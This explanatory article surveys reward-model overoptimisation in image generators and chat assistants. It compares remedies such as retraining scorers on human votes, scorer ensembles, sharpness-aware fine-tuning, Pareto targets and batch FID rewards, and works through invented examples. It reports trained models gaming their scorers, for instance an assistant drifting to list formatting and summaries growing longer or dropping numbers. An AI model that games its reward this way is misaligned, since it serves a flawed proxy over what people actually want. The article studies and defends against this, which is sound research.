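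2. For each of several hundred prompts, pair the highest-scoring late image with an image from the best stage so far.
3. Have people choose between them without knowing which is which.
4. Set aside some of the prompts for testing.
5. Retrain the scorer on the remaining new votes together with the old ones, so that it doesn't lose what it had learned about ordinary images.
6. Test it on the prompts that were set aside, and on ordinary pairs.
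7. Restart the search from the best stage with the new scorer, and have people check the results again.

In the invented run, images from generation 50 scored 1.1 points above those from generation 20, but people chose them only 37% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 37% win rate corresponds to a score gap of −0.53. Retraining therefore has to lower the later images' scores by about 1.6 points relative to the earlier ones.

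The pairing matters because the scorer learns only from differences between the two images. If both are too dark, the vote contains almost no information about darkness. The new votes also need extra weight, because 300 of them added to ImageReward's 137,000 comparisons would make up only 0.2% of the data.

More votes on ordinary images would help much less. Suppose one image in 10,000 has a flaw that the scorer rates very highly. A thousand random pairs from the original generator would contain 0.2 examples on average, so most such datasets would have none. If the search has spread the flaw to half of the late images, a thousand pairs, each with one late and one early image, would contain about 500 examples.

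*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from a chat assistant. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were formatted as lists, so the data gave no sign that people wanted more lists. After training against scorers built from these data, the assistant in several runs gave about half of its answers as lists. Votes on those later answers could have shown whether people minded the change.

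### Why new exploits appear

Retraining corrects the errors that the last search found. Suppose a scorer gives a drawing up to 2.0 extra points for dark ink and up to 1.2 for symmetry, and people value neither. The first search finds the larger bonus and produces dark drawings. Retraining on new votes removes that bonus, so the next search produces symmetrical drawings instead. Each search does less damage than the one before if the flaws keep getting smaller, but they may not.

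The correction can also go too far. If every rejected image was dark, the new scorer may underrate a night scene that people would like. Including some dark images that people like would reduce this risk.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when a generator and its scorer keep adapting to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. Fresh human votes make this less likely than updates from another model do, but they can't correct errors that the voters also miss.

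Coste and colleagues note that some developers of language models periodically retrain their scorers on fresh human data. To measure the benefit, an experimenter could collect the same number of votes on late outputs in one run and on ordinary outputs in another, then have new raters compare the results. Coste and colleagues kept their scorers fixed and leave open whether their remedy would still help if the scorers were retrained.

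### Retraining without votes

Researchers in evolutionary art tried a form of retraining long before modern image generators. Machado, Romero and colleagues (2007), in *On the development of evolutionary artificial artists*, trained neural networks to distinguish an evolutionary program's images from a fixed set of outside images with qualities that people recognise as aesthetic. Evolution then favoured images that the networks misclassified as outside ones. After each run, the new images were added to the training set as examples of the program's own work. The retrained networks could recognise such images, so the next run had to produce something different.

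*Breaking the Mould* (2020) extended this by carrying out several evolutionary runs in parallel before each retraining. It also encouraged variety within each style.

The method needs no votes, because it is always known which images the program made. But even an evolved image that people love joins the training set as a counterexample, so the next run has to move away from it. The method is good at changing style but doesn't necessarily move towards what people prefer.

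*Fake it till You Make It* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to train image generators. The method starts with 500 high-quality images and trains a classifier, GAN-RM, to distinguish them from the generator's output. The score is the classifier's confidence that an image belongs to the high-quality set. In each round, the generator makes 10 images per prompt, and training makes the highest-scoring one more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. The classifier then learns to recognise the improved generator's images before the next round.

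| Stage | FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FID of SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.06 | 62.83 |
| After round 1 | 66.20 | 62.36 |
| After round 2 | 64.98 | 62.13 |
| After round 3 | 63.61 | 61.95 |

Fourteen volunteers compared images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the trained version for 50 prompts. They chose the trained version 74.4% of the time, a clear win even if all the votes on each prompt are counted as one. No one compared images from different rounds, or with images from a run that kept the first classifier, so the study shows that the whole procedure worked but not that retraining the classifier was responsible.

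Generating the images took most of the time in GAN-RM, at 24 hours on four graphics processors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while training took two hours. GAN-RM depends heavily on the 500 chosen images. If they share a watermark or an unusual colour balance, the classifier can use that feature to recognise them, and the generator may learn to copy it.

### Combining several scorers

If different scorers make different mistakes, an image that exploits one of them should get ordinary scores from the others. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores:

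- Averaging takes the mean.
- Worst-case scoring takes the lowest.
- Disagreement-penalised scoring takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores.

The table applies these rules to four invented drawings, with λ = 0.5.

| Drawing | Real appeal | Three scores | Average | Worst case | Disagreement-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
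| Exploits one scorer | 0.2 | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Unusual but loved | 1.7 | 1.8, 1.7, 0.3 | 1.27 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Exploits all three | 0.2 | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

Averaging ranks the drawing that exploits one scorer above the pleasant one, because a single very high score can outweigh two low ones. The other two rules avoid this mistake, but worst-case scoring ranks the loved drawing far below the pleasant one because one scorer underrates it. The drawing that exploits every scorer ranks first under all three rules.

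The scores must also be on a common scale. Adding 5 to every score from one Bradley-Terry scorer doesn't change its predictions, but that scorer will then never give the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five scorers trained on the same data from different random starting points. To imitate disagreement between annotators, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 25% of the comparisons. With best-of-n, up to n = 12,500, the three rules for combining scores raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single scorer. Averaging still led to overoptimisation, but worst-case and disagreement-penalised scoring did not.

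In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also took a KL penalty, which at only 0.01 caused no noticeable loss of quality. Four or five scorers were usually enough.

These results look better than those a test with human annotators might have produced. The gold scorer provided the training labels, some of which were then randomly swapped, and also scored the results. The experiment therefore could not capture a bias that human annotators share, such as a liking for long answers.

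### Shared blind spots

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and reached a less optimistic conclusion. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 scorers from five base models that differed only in the random choices during their original training. The scorers were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But on two of the tasks, two scorers from different base models picked different best-of-16 outputs more than half the time.

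For summaries, the researchers compared best-of-n selection using one scorer with best-of-n selection using the average score from five. They then scored the results with a larger model trained on the same human comparisons.

| Scorers used for selection | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| One scorer | 85.3% |
| Five scorers from the same base model | 87.3% |
| Five scorers from different base models | 90.0% |

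Using different base models helped more, but each must be trained from scratch, which takes a lot of compute. Averaging usually worked about as well as the more cautious rules, and worst-case scoring was generally worse.

A second judge, PaLM 2, was not trained on the comparisons used to train the scorers. It also favoured the groups of scorers, but detected more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than the first judge did. The evaluation included no human comparisons of the results.

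Even combining five scorers from different base models did not stop the assistant from producing lists. In another task, summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. When the scorers checked factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Combining the scorers did not remove the exploit in each case because they all rewarded the same feature.

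A standard formula shows the limit. If k scorers have errors of variance 1, and any two errors have a correlation of c, the average score has an error variance of

c + (1 − c)/k

With c = 0.5, five scorers reduce the variance from 1 to 0.6, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.5. The correlation may be much higher on exploits than on ordinary images, because the search selects outputs that all the scorers overrate.

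Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that, for images, adding ImageReward to PickScore should protect better against gaming than adding HPSv2, which shares PickScore's base model. But all three scorers learned from people's quick choices, so they may share the errors in those choices.

Newer work tries to make groups of scorers use fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some designs in which several scorers share one large network and differ only in a small final layer, and others that average the weights of several trained scorers into one. It notes that a single scorer can still have systematic biases.

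Liu and colleagues averaged several saved versions of GAN-RM and used the result to select images. The images' average ImageReward score rose from 0.048 to 0.067. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap corresponds to a preference split of 50.5 to 49.5, which is too small for people to notice.

### Ignoring narrow peaks in the score

Some exploits depend on a very precise pattern of pixels, and a tiny change to the image makes the score collapse. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* therefore trains the generator on an estimate of the lowest score among slightly altered versions of an image:

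flattened score = score of the image after a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest

Suppose one image's score falls from 3.0 to 0.5 after such a step, while another's falls only from 2.0 to 1.9. Training on the flattened score favours the second image, whereas ordinary training would favour the first. The method also makes a similar small change to the generator's weights. It doesn't retrain the scorer, but finding the worst small changes adds computation to every training step.

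The table shows one comparison, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a reward-gradient method called DRaFT. Of the three scorers, only HPSv2.1 was used in training.

| Version | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| Ordinary training | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| Training on the flattened score | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |

Ordinary training slightly lowered PickScore, while training on the flattened score raised all three scores. It also raised the training score more than ordinary training did, so the improvement wasn't simply a result of learning less.

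The researchers found that PickScore tended to be lower when the training score had sharper peaks, with a correlation of −0.80. But they measured both as training progressed, and two quantities that change steadily over time can correlate without one causing the other. Seventeen people also compared images, and the researchers describe the results as supporting evidence too limited for firm conclusions.

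Flattening is unlikely to remove a broad bias. If a scorer rewards saturated colours, a slightly altered saturated image will still score highly.

### Giving each prompt its own target

Ba and colleagues argue that exploitation arises partly because training uses one target for every prompt, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. The loss they criticise is a constant minus the weighted sum of the scores. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so the problem is that the loss rewards a higher score even when the generator has already reached the best that the prompt allows.

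Their remedy first generates 50 images for each prompt and finds the Pareto frontier, the images that no other image matches or beats on every score. Suppose three images score (0.9, 0.6), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.5) on two scorers. The first two are on the frontier because each beats the other on one score. The third is worse than both on both scores, so training would move images like it towards the scores of the first two. Optimal transport matches images to targets to minimise the total squared distance between their scores.

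These targets come from 50 ordinary images, which are unlikely to include a very rare exploit. GPT-4o's checks then remove the scorers that start to fail. In the last stage, the targets come from the current generator's images, so they can keep rising. This allows further improvement but removes the protection against an exploit that all the remaining scorers reward.

The main experiment started with four scorers (CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP) and ended with only ICT and HP, which were better at predicting people's choices. Part of the accuracy test used a dataset from the team's own 2025 paper.

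Ten annotators compared images for prompts from a public collection. Ba and colleagues used the best checkpoint of each rival method, so the rivals benefited somewhat from early stopping.

| Compared with | Win rate of the Pareto method |
|---|---|
| Original generator | 76.3% |
| Training on HP alone | 61.3% |
| Training on HPS alone | 74.2% |
| Training on a weighted sum of all four scorers | 79.6% |

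This is good evidence that people preferred the trained generator to the original. The advantage over HP alone is less certain. The study used 300 prompts, but every reported win rate is a multiple of 1/93, which suggests that each may rest on only 93 results. The margin of error would then be about 10 percentage points.

The votes also suggest that adding weak scorers can do harm. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose images from the HP version over those from the weighted-sum version about 71% of the time, and would like the weighted-sum images about as much as the original generator's. This comparison is indirect, but unlike the earlier tests of groups of scorers, it uses human votes.

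The extra computation is modest. Finding the first frontiers took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each training step took 3% longer.

### Scoring a whole batch

Because single-image scores can't reward variety, Li and colleagues use the FID of a whole set of images instead.

The method replaces 50 of 5,000 generated images with new ones and recalculates FID. All 50 new images receive the same reward, which is higher when FID is lower. If the generator has begun to produce nearly identical lions, adding more of them should worsen FID. Training uses only the best quarter of the new images, and the generator remakes the full set of 5,000 every 10 steps.

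This training lowered FID from 8.30 to 5.77. Training on ImageReward instead raised FID to 34.26 and made the images repetitive, with strange rainbow patterns. The comparison favours the batch method because FID was its training target, but a similar measure based on a different image model also improved, from 230 to 165, so the gain was not limited to the features used in training.

The evidence on variety is mixed. One measure of how well the generator covers the variety in the real photographs rose from 0.870 to 0.895, while another fell from 0.753 to 0.726. The improvement also depended on adding random noise during generation, as in training, and almost disappeared with the faster method that adds none.

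Calculating FID took only 8% of each step's time. The larger limitation is that the experiments covered ImageNet classes, with no free-form prompts or human judges. Photographs are also a poor target for an artist who wants abstract drawings. The artist would need a large collection of suitable drawings, and the method would reward resemblance to those drawings even if people preferred something new.

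### Comparing the remedies fairly

A remedy can look effective just because it slows the search. After the same number of steps, a slower run will usually show less damage, but stopping the original run earlier might have worked equally well. A fair test compares remedies under equal selection pressure, or compares each method at the stage where it performs best.

| Remedy | Evidence from | Judge | What the comparison held equal |
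|---|---|---|---|
| Several scorers, best-of-n | Coste and colleagues; Eisenstein and colleagues | Larger models | Number of candidates |
| Several scorers, reinforcement learning | Coste and colleagues; Eisenstein and colleagues | Larger models | KL penalty, or distance from the original model |
| Retrained classifier | Liu and colleagues | 14 people and other scorers | No comparison with a fixed classifier |
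| Flattened score | *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* | Other scorers and 17 people | Number of training steps |
| Pareto targets | Ba and colleagues | Ten people and other scorers | Each method at its best checkpoint |
| Batch score | Li and colleagues | Image statistics | Training until the reward stopped rising |

Only the tests of several scorers controlled selection pressure directly, and they used models as judges. The Pareto study has the strongest human evidence, but it changed the targets, the scorers and the stopping rule together, so we can't tell from the votes how much each change contributed.

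A direct comparison would also need to give every remedy the same number of human votes. If retraining uses 300 votes per round, early stopping should get 300 more votes to find the peak. New raters could then compare each method's best images on prompts neither method had seen.
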